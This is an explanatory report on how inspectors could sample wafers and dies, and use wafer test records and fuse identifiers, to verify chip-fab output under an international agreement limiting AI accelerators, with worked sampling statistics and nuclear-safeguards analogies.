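# Sampling wafers and dies to confirm what a chip fab produced

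## What an inspector would be checking in a chip fab

Wafer and die sampling is a proposed way to check what a semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, has produced. An inspector would pick silicon wafers, or individual chips (dies) cut from them, at random, compare them with the fab's test records and declared designs, and take a few apart under a microscope. The method would support an international agreement limiting AI accelerators, the chips designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Researchers have outlined such agreements since 2023, but none is in force.

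Fabs are a good place to check because so few can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to produce them. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, partly because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor. But the same production lines also make other products, so an inspector has to work out which wafers are for AI chips. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and some of the processes used for AI chips are also used for smartphone chips.

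### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A chip begins as a layout file, a drawing of every shape on every layer. A mask shop turns the file into a set of masks, at least one for each patterned layer. A mask is a plate about 15 centimetres square that carries a layer's pattern at four times its final size. Every design needs its own set, and a set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars.

The fab starts with blank wafers, polished silicon discs 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. To build a layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive resist and pass the wafer to a lithography scanner, which projects the mask's pattern onto one patch of the wafer at a time. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts into the areas that the remaining resist doesn't cover, and a polisher flattens the surface for the next layer. The cycle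 repeats dozens of times over about three months. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the higher ones form the metal wires that connect them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites ASML's figure of up to 100 layers in a modern chip.

Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, in a sealed carrier. The fab's software gives each lot a product code and a recipe (the list of steps and masks) and logs every machine the lot passes through. An inspector would first learn what a carrier holds from the software's database, which belongs to the party under inspection.

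Wafer sort follows the last layer. A tester presses fine probes onto the contacts of each die, the patch of silicon that will become one chip, and records which dies work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies. A packaging plant, often on another site and sometimes under another owner, mounts the good dies. For most leading accelerators, it places the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only three companies make. A final test checks the packaged chip, and the manufacturer may sell chips of one design as several products, depending on how fast they run and how many of their parts work.

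An inspector could draw samples at any of these stages. A wafer taken midway has its lower layers exposed, which saves the laboratory much work, but it lacks the wiring, and the fab could still change the circuit in later layers. A finished wafer has all its layers, and every die is still in its original position, so the laboratory can compare it with its neighbours and match it to its test results. A packaged chip is what the customer receives, but the laboratory has to remove the package, and it can trace the die to a particular wafer only if the die stores an identifier.

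### How many dies a wafer holds

The scanner limits the size of a die because it can print a field of at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure. The optics can keep a slit of light 26 mm wide in focus, and the mask and wafer sweep past that slit to expose the field's 33 mm length. The pattern on the mask is four times as long and wide as the field, so it takes up 104 by 132 mm, which is nearly all the plate can hold. The field's area is 858 mm², and the fab would have to stitch exposures together to make a larger die. The die of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, measures 814 mm², or 95% of the field, so each exposure prints one. Designers who want more silicon generally join several dies in one package.

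The number of dies on a wafer follows from geometry. A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 mm², and dividing by 814 gives 86.8. That figure is too high, because rectangular dies do not fit neatly into a circle and the ones that overhang the edge are useless. A common approximation subtracts them:

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of the die. The quantity √(2S) is the diagonal of a square die, so the second term subtracts one die for every diagonal that fits around the circumference. With d = 300 and S = 814, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer. This is the gross count, which includes dies that don't work. The true count differs by a few, depending on the shape of the die, the width of the cutting lanes and the unusable rim. A full lot of 25 wafers has about 1,575 gross dies.

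A phone processor of 100 mm² would give about 640 dies by the same formula. Anyone can tell those two products apart by looking at the grid on a finished wafer. The grid helps much less if the fab declares one large die as another, because some network switch chips and server processors are also close to the field limit.

The arithmetic also shows how small a serious violation could be. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep clusters with the computing power of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. About a quarter of the gross dies on one wafer would reach that limit if they all worked, and one hidden lot has enough die positions for nearly a hundred such clusters. The dies would still need memory and packaging before anyone could use them, which is one reason to monitor those steps too.

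### Four false declarations

The simplest way to make a false declaration is to produce accelerators in a lot that the database lists as something else, such as network switches. A sample can reveal this, because the die will not match the declared design. But the fab could also use only part of the lot for the undeclared design. It could process three wafers out of 25 with different masks, or put two designs side by side on one mask, as foundries already do on shared wafers for small customers. An inspector who takes a single die from each wafer could miss a design that occupies one corner of every exposure field. An 814 mm² die leaves no room in the field for another die, but smaller accelerators do, so the inspector needs to look at a whole field before choosing a die from it.

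Extra wafers of a declared design are much harder to detect by sampling, because their dies come from the declared masks, match the declared layout and pass any laboratory comparison. The evidence of a violation is in the counts of wafers started, finished and shipped. A die can help only through its identifier, for instance if a chip found in a data centre stores a lot number that is missing from the fab's records. A fab can also produce a surplus without making extra wafers. If 44 of the 63 dies on each wafer work and the fab reports 32, it has 12 undeclared good dies per wafer.

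A fab could also alter a declared design by leaving out a security circuit that the agreement requires, adding a hidden way to bypass it, or adding more arithmetic units. A mask prints the same pattern on every field, so any change to the masks will appear in every die they produce, and a thorough examination of one die can expose it. The number of lots the inspector samples still matters, because the fab could use the altered masks for only a few. The larger difficulty is finding the change among tens of billions of transistors, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can verify an advanced chip after manufacture.

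Finally, the fab or designer could report a product as less capable than it is. The silicon may still match its declared layout, because manufacturers routinely switch off parts of a die with fuses or firmware. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check for false performance figures. The rough way is to compare the new device with known ones. A more precise method is to strip and scan the chip to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle, and to measure its clock speed separately, for example from its electromagnetic emissions. Scanning the layout shows the most the silicon can do. To learn how much of that a customer can use, the inspector has to power up the finished product or read its fuses.

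### Wafers outside the sample

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers in a month but lists only 9,900 of them. Even an inspector who examines every listed wafer with a better microscope would not examine the other 100.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes other tools for detecting under-reported production, none of which involves looking inside a chip: instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site. A fab might also run undeclared machines in a hidden room, or a state might build an undeclared fab. To detect these, Baker proposes using satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of the building's layout, and short-notice inspections of suspect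 sites.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a cruder check, in which inspectors bound a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This bound is loose. Suppose a scanner exposes 160 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 20 passes through it. That scanner can complete at most eight wafers an hour, or 192 a day. If the fab declares 150 a day, it could make 42 more without exceeding the bound, enough for over 2,600 gross dies of the H100's size. Time lost to maintenance would narrow the gap, but the fab could also use it to explain the gap. Counting machines can rule out very large underreporting, but detecting smaller amounts requires counting the wafers themselves.

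The nuclear record suggests that incomplete lists are a serious weakness. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards. But those safeguards were designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The comparison is imperfect because an advanced fab is much harder to hide than a nuclear facility. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity they would need. If that is right, unlisted wafers inside a known fab are the more immediate worry.

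### Proposals for AI agreements

The idea of inspecting random samples of AI chips dates from 2023 and at first mainly concerned chips already in data centres. Baker extended it to chips soon after production. Inspectors would pick chips by their identifiers, have the operator present them and check that nobody had tampered with the features the agreement requires. According to Baker, random sampling finds violations quickly, provided that there are many offending items and the compliant ones do not vastly outnumber them.

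Wasil and colleagues include fab inspections among ten verification methods and give them two purposes. The first is to establish how many chips a fab makes and of what kind, based on its equipment and floor area. The second is to confirm that the chips contain any control mechanisms the parties have agreed on, and for this they propose examining a sample, possibly midway through production.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make the same distinction more sharply by listing two separate mechanisms. The first would use inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check the fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production, which they think is feasible in under a year. In the second, experts would review chip designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement them. They suggest using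 a small group of experts from each country, with strong security to keep the designs from leaking.

Baker and colleagues propose the most detailed laboratory analysis. They would take a random sample of chips, remove the layers one by one, and scan each layer to check that the manufactured layout matches the claimed one and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed circuit. They acknowledge that this might be too slow to catch a hidden circuit in time. To speed it up, they suggest working in parallel, at the limit stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer, or scanning only a critical part such as the security module. Working in parallel requires more equipment and destroys more chips, while a partial scan would miss a change elsewhere on the die.

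All of these proposals use sampling mainly to find missing or altered circuits, and rely on other methods to count and identify chips. Finding a hidden change requires nanometre-scale images of the relevant circuits and a trusted reference, but only a few chips. Checking that a lot declared as phone processors contains them requires only coarse features, but inspectors must check many lots, so each check has to be cheap. Scher and colleagues expect the coarse check to work for now, because current AI chips stand out by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication units. They also concede that a chip's outward characteristics are a poor guide to its function, and that no clear line separates AI chips from others.

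Work published in 2026 has added more on counting chips than on sampling them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found fab inspections in three and production tracking in six. Their table of policies for newly made chips has no separate entry for sampling wafers or dies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes taking chips apart for a different purpose. If an agreement bans research into better AI chips, independent teardowns could show whether new products are still improving. A few examples of each new product might be enough, since the teardowns would check how good the chips are rather than how many exist.

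Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start at fabrication, including that of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Facilities where monitoring was not feasible would have to stop producing AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that is not yet written.

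## How many lots, wafers and dies to sample

A large fab processes hundreds of thousands of wafers a year, and a laboratory can take apart only a few of their dies. The number of items an inspector must draw depends on the number of items on the fab's list (N), the number of violating items among them (D), and the chance the inspecting body will accept of missing all of the violating items (β). The detection probability is 1 − β. An item can be a lot, a wafer or a die, provided the inspector uses the same unit throughout.

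The fab's records supply N, but the other two are political choices, since D depends on how large a violation the parties want to catch. Nuclear inspectors have agreed figures to start from, but governments have not agreed on any for AI chips. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year, with 50% probability.

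### The chance of missing every violation

Suppose a list has ten lots, two of them violating, and the inspector draws three at random. The first draw misses with probability 8/10, the second with probability 7/9 and the third with probability 6/8. The product is 0.467, so the inspector has a 53% chance of finding a violation. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, where the inspector never draws the same item twice. For a sample of n items,

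β = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is exact but awkward to solve for n, because n is the number of factors. It is easier to start from the violating lots. In the example, the draw leaves seven lots unexamined. The first violating lot is among them with probability 7/10 and the second with probability 6/9, which again gives 0.467. In general,

β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

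There are now D factors, and they are nearly equal. Replacing each denominator with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, makes the factors identical, and the equation is then easy to solve:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

The IAEA's 1982 safeguards manual gives the same formula in different notation. It also gives a simpler version, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), which leaves out the correction and slightly overstates the sample size. The IAEA's safeguards glossary still uses the simpler version. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the simpler version never exceeds the exact sample size by more than three in cases relevant to safeguards.

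When the violating items are a small fraction of the list, n is close to ln(1/β) divided by that fraction. For 95% detection, ln(20) is about 3, so the inspector needs to sample about 3 divided by the fraction, whatever the length of the list. But a violation of fixed size is a smaller fraction of a longer list, so finding it takes more samples. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine in data centres to detect unauthorised training runs. To catch a run the size of Google's PaLM language model with 90% probability, they would need 29 samples a year from an owner with 1,000 chips, but about 3,000 from an owner with 100,000.

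### Comparison with factory quality control

Manufacturers also check quality by sampling, but many of their plans tolerate some defects. A buyer might test 125 items from a lot and accept the lot if no more than three fail. A lot with 1% defective items would pass about 96% of the time. The main international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), uses the threat of rejection to make the producer keep its average quality at an agreed level, and it limits the buyer's risk from an occasional poor lot. This approach suits accidental defects, but a lot in which one item in 240 was a deliberate violation would pass the 125-item test more than 99% of the time.

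An arms inspector would use a zero-acceptance plan, in which a single violating item counts as detection. Industry has such plans too. The IAEA manual adopts a zero-acceptance plan because this type needs the fewest samples, and it treats the response to a detection as a separate decision. In a fab, the obvious response would be to examine the rest of the lot and every other lot that used the same masks.

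As ISO notes, the 2026 edition of the standard also includes skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors check only some lots from a producer with a good record. This would be risky in a treaty, since a fab could build a clean record and then put its violations in the lots it expects inspectors to skip.

### One fab's output for a year

Consider a hypothetical fab that makes 600,000 wafers a year in 24,000 lots of 25. A violator wants 100,000 undeclared accelerators and gets 40 good dies from each wafer. It needs 2,500 wafers, or one in every 240. If it fills whole lots with the undeclared design, 100 lots violate. For 95% detection,

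n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) × (24,000 − 49.5) ≈ 707 lots

One wafer from each of these lots is enough, because all 25 wafers in a violating lot violate. The violator could instead spread the undeclared design thinly, with one wafer in each of 2,500 lots. The unit is then the wafer:

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/2,500)) × (600,000 − 1,249.5) ≈ 717 wafers

The two answers are close because the violating fraction is 1 in 240 in both cases. If the inspector draws 717 lots at random and takes one random wafer from each, every pick has a 1 in 240 chance of finding a violation, however the violator has arranged its wafers. Taking many wafers from a few lots is much worse. All the wafers from 29 lots would make a sample of 725, but if the violator used whole lots, the chance of finding a violating lot would be only 11%.

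A sample of 717 wafers is 0.12% of the fab's output, or about two wafers a day. A sample of this size is much less effective at detecting smaller violations. The table assumes the violating wafers are in separate lots.

| Undeclared accelerators | Violating wafers | Share of output | Wafers to sample for 95% detection | Chance that 717 wafers reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 240 | 717 | 95% |
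| 50,000 | 1,250 | 1 in 480 | 1,435 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 1 in 2,400 | 7,145 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1 in 24,000 | about 67,800 | 3% |

Even the last row is far above the 16-H100 limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Random sampling at a fab can't enforce a limit that low, but it can make a large diversion very likely to be detected.

The parties could also accept a lower detection probability. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. Detecting the violation of 100,000 accelerators with these probabilities would require sampling about 54, 166 and 552 wafers, respectively. Melman argued in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) that flawless reliability was unattainable and unnecessary, because an inspection system works if it makes evasion extremely difficult.

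If all 717 sampled wafers match their declarations, the inspector can say that a violation involving one wafer in 240 would have had a 95% chance of showing up. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the fab complied, because that also depends on how likely a violation was to begin with. Inspectors checking plant shipments for pests face the same limit. Guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, states that sampling can never prove a pest absent and can only show, with a known confidence, that infestation is below a given level.

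### When the test misses some violating dies

The figures above assume that the laboratory recognises every violating die it examines. Detection requires both selecting a violating item and identifying it, and the IAEA treats these as separate probabilities. If the test misses 20% of violating dies, the detection probability with 717 wafers falls from 95% to 91%. To get back to 95%, the inspector has to divide the sample size by roughly 0.8, which gives about 884 lots if whole lots violate, or 897 wafers if the violation is spread out.

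Another remedy would be to test a second die from each wafer. If the misses were independent, both tests would fail only 4% of the time. They may not be, because a test that fails to recognise a disguised design on one die will probably fail on the next die from the same wafer, which is a copy. A larger sample won't help if the violator learns which designs the test misses and uses only those.

### Detection within a month or within a year

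Detecting a violation within a month takes about as many samples per year as detecting it within a year, if the size of the violation stays the same. A violator who makes all 100,000 accelerators in one month has to put 2,500 violating wafers among that month's 50,000, or one in 20. That is twelve times their share of a full year's wafers, so each month's sample can be about a twelfth of the size of the annual one. For 95% detection, the formula gives 59 wafers a month, or 708 a year, slightly fewer than the 717 for the annual goal.

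A violator that spread its 2,500 wafers evenly over the year would still have time to accumulate chips, because each monthly sample of 59 would have only a 22% chance of including one of them. The cumulative chance of detection would pass 50% during the third month, by which time the violator would have made about 23,000 accelerators. Catching it in the first month with 95% probability would require sampling about 712 wafers every month, or more than 8,500 a year. An agreement therefore has to set both a quantity and a deadline for detection.

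Shavit found a similar pattern in data centres. An owner could run an illegal training run on fewer chips for longer, but this would raise its chance of evading detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would sample each chip more times during the run.

These calculations count from the moment of the draw. The time a laboratory needs to delayer a die comes on top.

### When one die represents its wafer

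One die is usually enough to establish which design a wafer carries. If each exposure field holds one die, all the dies on the wafer have the same layout, so examining all 63 on a wafer of H100-sized chips would add little to what the inspector learned from the first. Examining wafers from other lots is a better use of the effort.

The main exception is the shared, or multi-project, wafer, whose masks carry several designs. If an undeclared design takes up one of four equal positions in each field on the 2,500 violating wafers, a die picked at random from one of those wafers has a one in four chance of being that design. The chance that each pick finds it falls from 1 in 240 to 1 in 960, and the inspector would need about 2,870 dies. If the inspector instead images a whole field on each wafer and then takes one die of each design in it, the number of wafers needed returns to 717.

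A fab could also print different designs on different parts of a wafer by changing masks partway through each exposure step. This would slow the scanner. The inspector could check for different designs by imaging the whole wafer before choosing a field.

One wafer does not represent its lot in the same way, because the fab could use different masks for part of the lot.

### Dividing the list by product

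An inspector will usually want to divide the list into groups of similar items, which statisticians call strata. Wafers that the fab declares as phone processors need different reference images from wafers declared as network switches, and a violator can hide wafers more easily in some groups than in others. However, a violator could also spread wafers across the groups, with too few in each for any one sample to be likely to catch them.

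The IAEA manual shows that this doesn't work if the inspector calculates each group's sample as though the whole violation were in that group. With the simple formula, the inspector draws a fraction 1 − β^(1/D) of every group. If D₁ of the D violating items are in the first group, the chance of missing them all is about β^(D₁/D), and the same form applies to the other groups. Multiplying these chances adds the exponents, which sum to one because there are D violating items in total. The overall chance of missing the violation is therefore about β, however the violator divides it. In the manual's example of a uranium fuel plant with seven strata, the chance of missing everything was between 4.3% and 4.9% for three ways of diverting 1,500 kg, against a target of 5%. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, presents the same property as a valuable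 feature of the IAEA's approach.

In the example fab, suppose 360,000 wafers a year carry phone processors, 180,000 carry switches and server processors, and 60,000 carry declared accelerators. The samples would be 432, 216 and 72 wafers, or 720 in all. Dividing the list therefore adds only a few wafers, from rounding up.

The manual's analysis suggests that expensive testing is not a reason to sample a group less. Once the parties have fixed the size of the violation and the detection probability, the sample size does not depend on the cost of each test. A violator who knew that the inspector neglected one group would use that group for the violation.

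### Quick tests and precise tests

Nuclear inspectors save effort by using tests of different precision. The IAEA distinguishes three types of defect: a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is missing from an item; a partial defect, where some fraction remains; and a bias defect, where only a small part is missing. A quick test finds gross defects, and the 1982 manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about as much as it should. Smaller discrepancies need a careful measurement, often in a laboratory.

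Fewer items need the careful measurement, because a violator who takes less from each item has to tamper with more of them. The manual's fuel plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each. A violator who diverts 1,500 kg by emptying containers has to empty 75, and the inspector has to check 470 for a 95% chance of detecting it. If tipping reveals any container with more than half its contents missing, a careful violator takes just under half from each of about 150 containers. The inspector then needs precise measurements on 238 containers for the same chance of detection.

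A fab inspector could work in the same way, although the analogy is loose. An accelerator in a lot declared as phone processors is a gross defect, and a coarse image of the die may be enough to reveal it. The inspector would do this check on all 720 sampled wafers. A missing security circuit in a declared accelerator is more like a bias defect, and finding it could require delayering, but only for wafers declared as accelerators. If the fab left the circuit out of 100,000 chips, 2,500 of the 60,000 wafers declared as accelerators would be in violation. The 72 sampled wafers from that group would be enough for a 95% chance of detection, assuming the laboratory can find the change when it examines an affected die.

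The saving disappears if even a few altered chips matter. In the nuclear case, a violator who takes a little from each container needs many containers to collect enough material for a weapon. An accelerator with an altered security circuit is fully usable on its own, so there is no reason to expect subtle violations to be more numerous than crude ones.

### When to draw, and from which list

A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so roughly 6,000 of the year's 24,000 lots are in process on any day. If inspectors made ten visits on random dates, they would have a 94% chance of finding a particular lot in process at least once. If the fab shipped each lot three days after completing it, they would have only an 8% chance of finding that lot after it was finished but before it shipped.

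Boyer and colleagues proposed solving this problem at uranium enrichment plants by having the operator hold each cylinder for an agreed time before using or shipping it. Fewer visits require longer holds, so they paired six visits a year with a hold of 32 days, ten visits with 20 days, 14 with 14, and 18 with 11. They judged that between ten and 14 visits a year would be tolerable for both sides. A chipmaker might object more strongly, because holding finished lots for 14 days would tie up about 920 lots, or 23,000 wafers, in the example fab. An inspector stationed at the fab could avoid most of this delay by drawing two wafers a day.

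Drawing only from finished wafers would also let a violator record undeclared wafers as scrap and remove them before the draw, since fabs routinely scrap wafers that go wrong. The inspector should therefore draw from a list of every wafer the fab starts, and the fab should have to produce the remains of any wafer it claims to have scrapped. The inspector could number the wafers at the start, then randomly choose which wafer to take and at what stage. Some draws would catch wafers that never reach the end of the line, and others would show the completed circuit.

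The fab also has to commit to its list before it learns which items the inspector has picked. Otherwise, if the inspector picks a lot of undeclared accelerators listed as switches, the fab can correct the entry and present the lot as an ordinary declared product. Every selected item would then match its record, whatever the sample size. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered this problem for items on an assembly line under a limit on military production, and held that a sampling system has to allow for tampering with the population before the inspector draws from it.

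The order of events prevents this. The fab first records each lot's product, wafer count and mask set in a form it can't later alter. It could send the list to a sealed computer, or give the inspector a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The hash has the advantage of revealing nothing about the fab's customers until the inspector asks for an entry. The two sides then generate the random numbers together, so that the fab can't predict the draw and the inspector can't use it to target a particular company's designs. Finally, the fab presents the selected wafers promptly, which limits its time to substitute others.

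Nuclear inspectors have tried a version of this. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States. Each day, staff entered declarations about uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies into a computer "mailbox" before they knew whether an inspection would follow. New items had to stay available for inspection for an agreed time. IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times and checked items against the declarations. Because the plant had committed to its entries in advance, the inspectors could draw conclusions about items that had arrived or left the production line while they were away. The trial is good evidence that a working factory can operate such a system, but a fab would have to declare far more items, and its product list is a commercial secret.

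### An inspectee who knows the plan

A treaty would probably make the sampling plan known to both sides, and a violator would adapt to it. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s. In Dresher's game, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can violate once and sees every inspection, so it knows how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the solution and extends it to repeated violations that differ in value.

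Suppose an inspector can make one visit in twelve months, and a violator gains one unit if it succeeds and loses one if the inspector catches it. If the inspector chooses each month with equal probability, the violator can wait for the visit and violate afterwards. This works unless the visit comes in December, so the violator's expected gain is 11/12. Under the best schedule, the inspector comes with probability 1/(n + 1) when n months are left and the visit is unused, and with certainty in the last month. Each of the first eleven months then has a probability of 1/13, and December has 2/13. This reduces the violator's expected gain to 11/13, or 0.85, whether it violates in January or waits for the visit. Under von Stengel's general formula, three inspections reduce the gain to 0.55 and six reduce it to 0.18.

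The inspector can do better by announcing the probabilities in advance and sticking to them. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the inspectee does best to act legally while any inspections remain. The inspector can therefore publish the plan, as long as the individual draws stay secret. But the inspectee is free to violate after the last inspection.

An inspector can avoid that problem by not working to a fixed quota. If the inspector selects each wafer independently with a 1 in 837 chance, they will draw about 717 wafers in an average year, give or take a few dozen, and the detection probability will still be about 95%. The fab gains nothing by counting past draws, because they don't change the next wafer's chance of being picked.

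Later work relaxed some of Dresher's assumptions. As von Stengel notes, Avenhaus and Canty studied sequential inspections in which it matters how soon the inspector detects the violation. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), they also allowed for tests that miss violations or raise false alarms. The same survey describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour that bears on dividing effort between two fabs. If each additional unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread effort over both. If each unit adds more, the inspector should pick one fab at random and concentrate on it. Wafer sampling is the first case, since the 700th wafer adds much less than the first. Visits that take a lot of effort to set up can be closer to the second case, because half the effort needed to get a team and its equipment into a fab finds nothing.

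The payoffs also help in choosing β. A potential violator who cares only about expected gain will comply if the detection probability multiplied by the penalty exceeds the chance of going undetected multiplied by the prize. The penalty therefore has to exceed a nineteenth of the prize at 95% detection, and the whole prize at 50%. Even the larger sample might not deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from undeclared accelerators or doubts that anyone would punish it.

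## Wafer test records and identifiers written into each die

Chipmakers test almost every die before packaging it, because a faulty die wastes everything else in the package. They keep the results to learn why dies fail. An inspector could use these records to check a sampled die in minutes without damaging it, and to look for irregularities across every tested wafer. The main weakness of the records is that the chipmaker being inspected writes them.

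### The data on one wafer

A laser engraves a number near the rim of each wafer, and cameras on the fab's machines read it as the wafer moves through the line. The number links the wafer to its entry in the fab's database. It lies outside the dies, so it can't be used to identify a die once the packaging plant has cut up the wafer.

After the wiring is in place, the fab measures small test structures in the scribe lines, the lanes between dies where the saw will cut. *Data-Efficient Prediction of Minimum Operating Voltage via Inter- and Intra-Wafer Variation Alignment* (2024) lists transistors, resistors, capacitors and chains of vias, the vertical links between layers. It also describes a second set inside each die, typically at the corners. The scribe-line measurements depend on how the process ran, so an inspector can learn little about the design from them.

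Wafer sort depends much more on the design. The tester reaches the die through a probe card, a plate of fine needles arranged to match the die's contacts. A large processor can need tens of thousands of needles, and a card for one design normally won't fit another. Some cards touch several dies at once. The tester runs a program that sends signals into the die's circuits, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and measures properties such as current and speed. The program then gives the die a bin number, a code for a pass or for a type of failure. Manufacturers also use bins to decide which product a working die will become.

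A wafer map shows each die's bin number at its position on the wafer. Tolani (2026) analysed a public collection of 811,457 such maps in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*. Each map is a grid with a zero where there is no die, a one for a working die and a two for a failed die. On every map, the total number of ones and twos matched the die count stored with it.

Many testers write their results in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF). Semiconductor Engineering's *Introduction to Test Data Formats* describes an STDF file as a stream of records that the tester can write while it works, so an interrupted test may still leave usable data. Some records identify the lot, the test program and the wafer. Each die has a record of its coordinates, bin and test time, alongside its individual measurements.

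The packaging plant needs the map but not all the measurements. The E142 standard from SEMI (2024), the chip equipment industry's association, defines the data for maps of wafers and of the frames, strips and trays that later carry the dies. According to Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map*, a manual for factory software, the maps can include bin codes, device identifiers and transfers. A plant that logs every transfer can follow a die from its place on the wafer into a package even if the die has no identifier of its own. Huntley, in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, recommends tracking individual devices for commercial reasons, such as limiting the size of a recall.

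### Identifiers in fuses

A fuse on a chip is a tiny link that the manufacturer can permanently alter with a current or a laser, and a row of fuses can store a number. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that contains the die's lot, wafer, and X and Y coordinates on the wafer. The company writes this number during the device's first test. The serial numbers in Microchip's *Signature* combine the same details, and software can read but not rewrite them.

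NVIDIA's Tegra mobile processors have a more detailed identifier. U-Boot, a program that starts up small computers, assembles it from several groups of fuses. Four bits give the type of chip, four the vendor, six the fab, 26 the lot, and six the wafer, while nine each give the die's column and row on the wafer. Six bits can number 64 wafers, more than enough for a lot of 25. Anyone who can run this code on a Tegra chip can find out which wafer it came from and its position on that wafer.

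An IEEE engineering standard would make such numbers easier to read across manufacturers. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) reported that the standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, set a general format for chip identifiers, along with languages for programming and reading them. But a shared format can't ensure that manufacturers include an identifier or fill it in truthfully.

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators also contain a cryptographic identity. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses during production, and that NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. The key proves identity better than a serial number does, because the chip can sign a fresh challenge without revealing the key, and a chip with only a copied serial number can't produce that signature. However, the key contains no wafer number or position,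 so the manufacturer would have to give inspectors a table linking each key to an entry on a wafer map.

### Estimating die size and output

An inspector can estimate the size of a die from the number of dies on the map by reversing the dies-per-wafer formula. A tutorial from Critical Manufacturing uses a wafer with 520 dies. On a 300 mm wafer, each die would be about 122 mm², far smaller than an H100. The shape of the grid gives the die's proportions. If a map of a 300 mm wafer has 11 dies in its widest row and nine in its tallest column, each die is roughly 24 to 27 mm wide and 29 to 33 mm high, close to the largest size a scanner can print.

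The inspector would then compare the map with the grid on the wafer. This would expose H100-sized accelerators that the fab listed as phone processors, but not ones it listed as switch chips of the same size.

Counting wafers from test records is less reliable, because some wafers have no record for innocent reasons. A full lot has 25 wafers, but the median lot in Tolani's data has 24 maps. If every lot in the hypothetical fab that makes 600,000 wafers a year lacked one map, 24,000 wafers a year would have no test record. That is nearly ten times the 2,500 wafers a violator would need for 100,000 accelerators. An inspector would have to match each missing map to a scrapped wafer or other physical remains.

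Test times provide another check. If a tester handles one accelerator at a time and takes a minute on each, testing 2,500 wafers would take 2,625 hours, or about 109 days on one machine. An inspector could look for unexplained gaps of that length in the testers' logs. But a violator with a dozen testers could split the work among them, leaving a gap of about nine days on each, which would be hard to distinguish from maintenance.

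The pattern of failures is also informative, because process faults tend to form rings, scratches or clusters. To measure how much each aspect of the pattern reveals, Tolani trained the same kind of neural network on four versions of 25,513 maps to identify eight types of defect. Scores run from zero to one and give each type equal weight. With only the outline of the dies, the network scored 0.38. Adding the number of failures raised this to 0.58, and adding their rough distance from the centre raised it to 0.74. With the complete maps, it scored 0.86.

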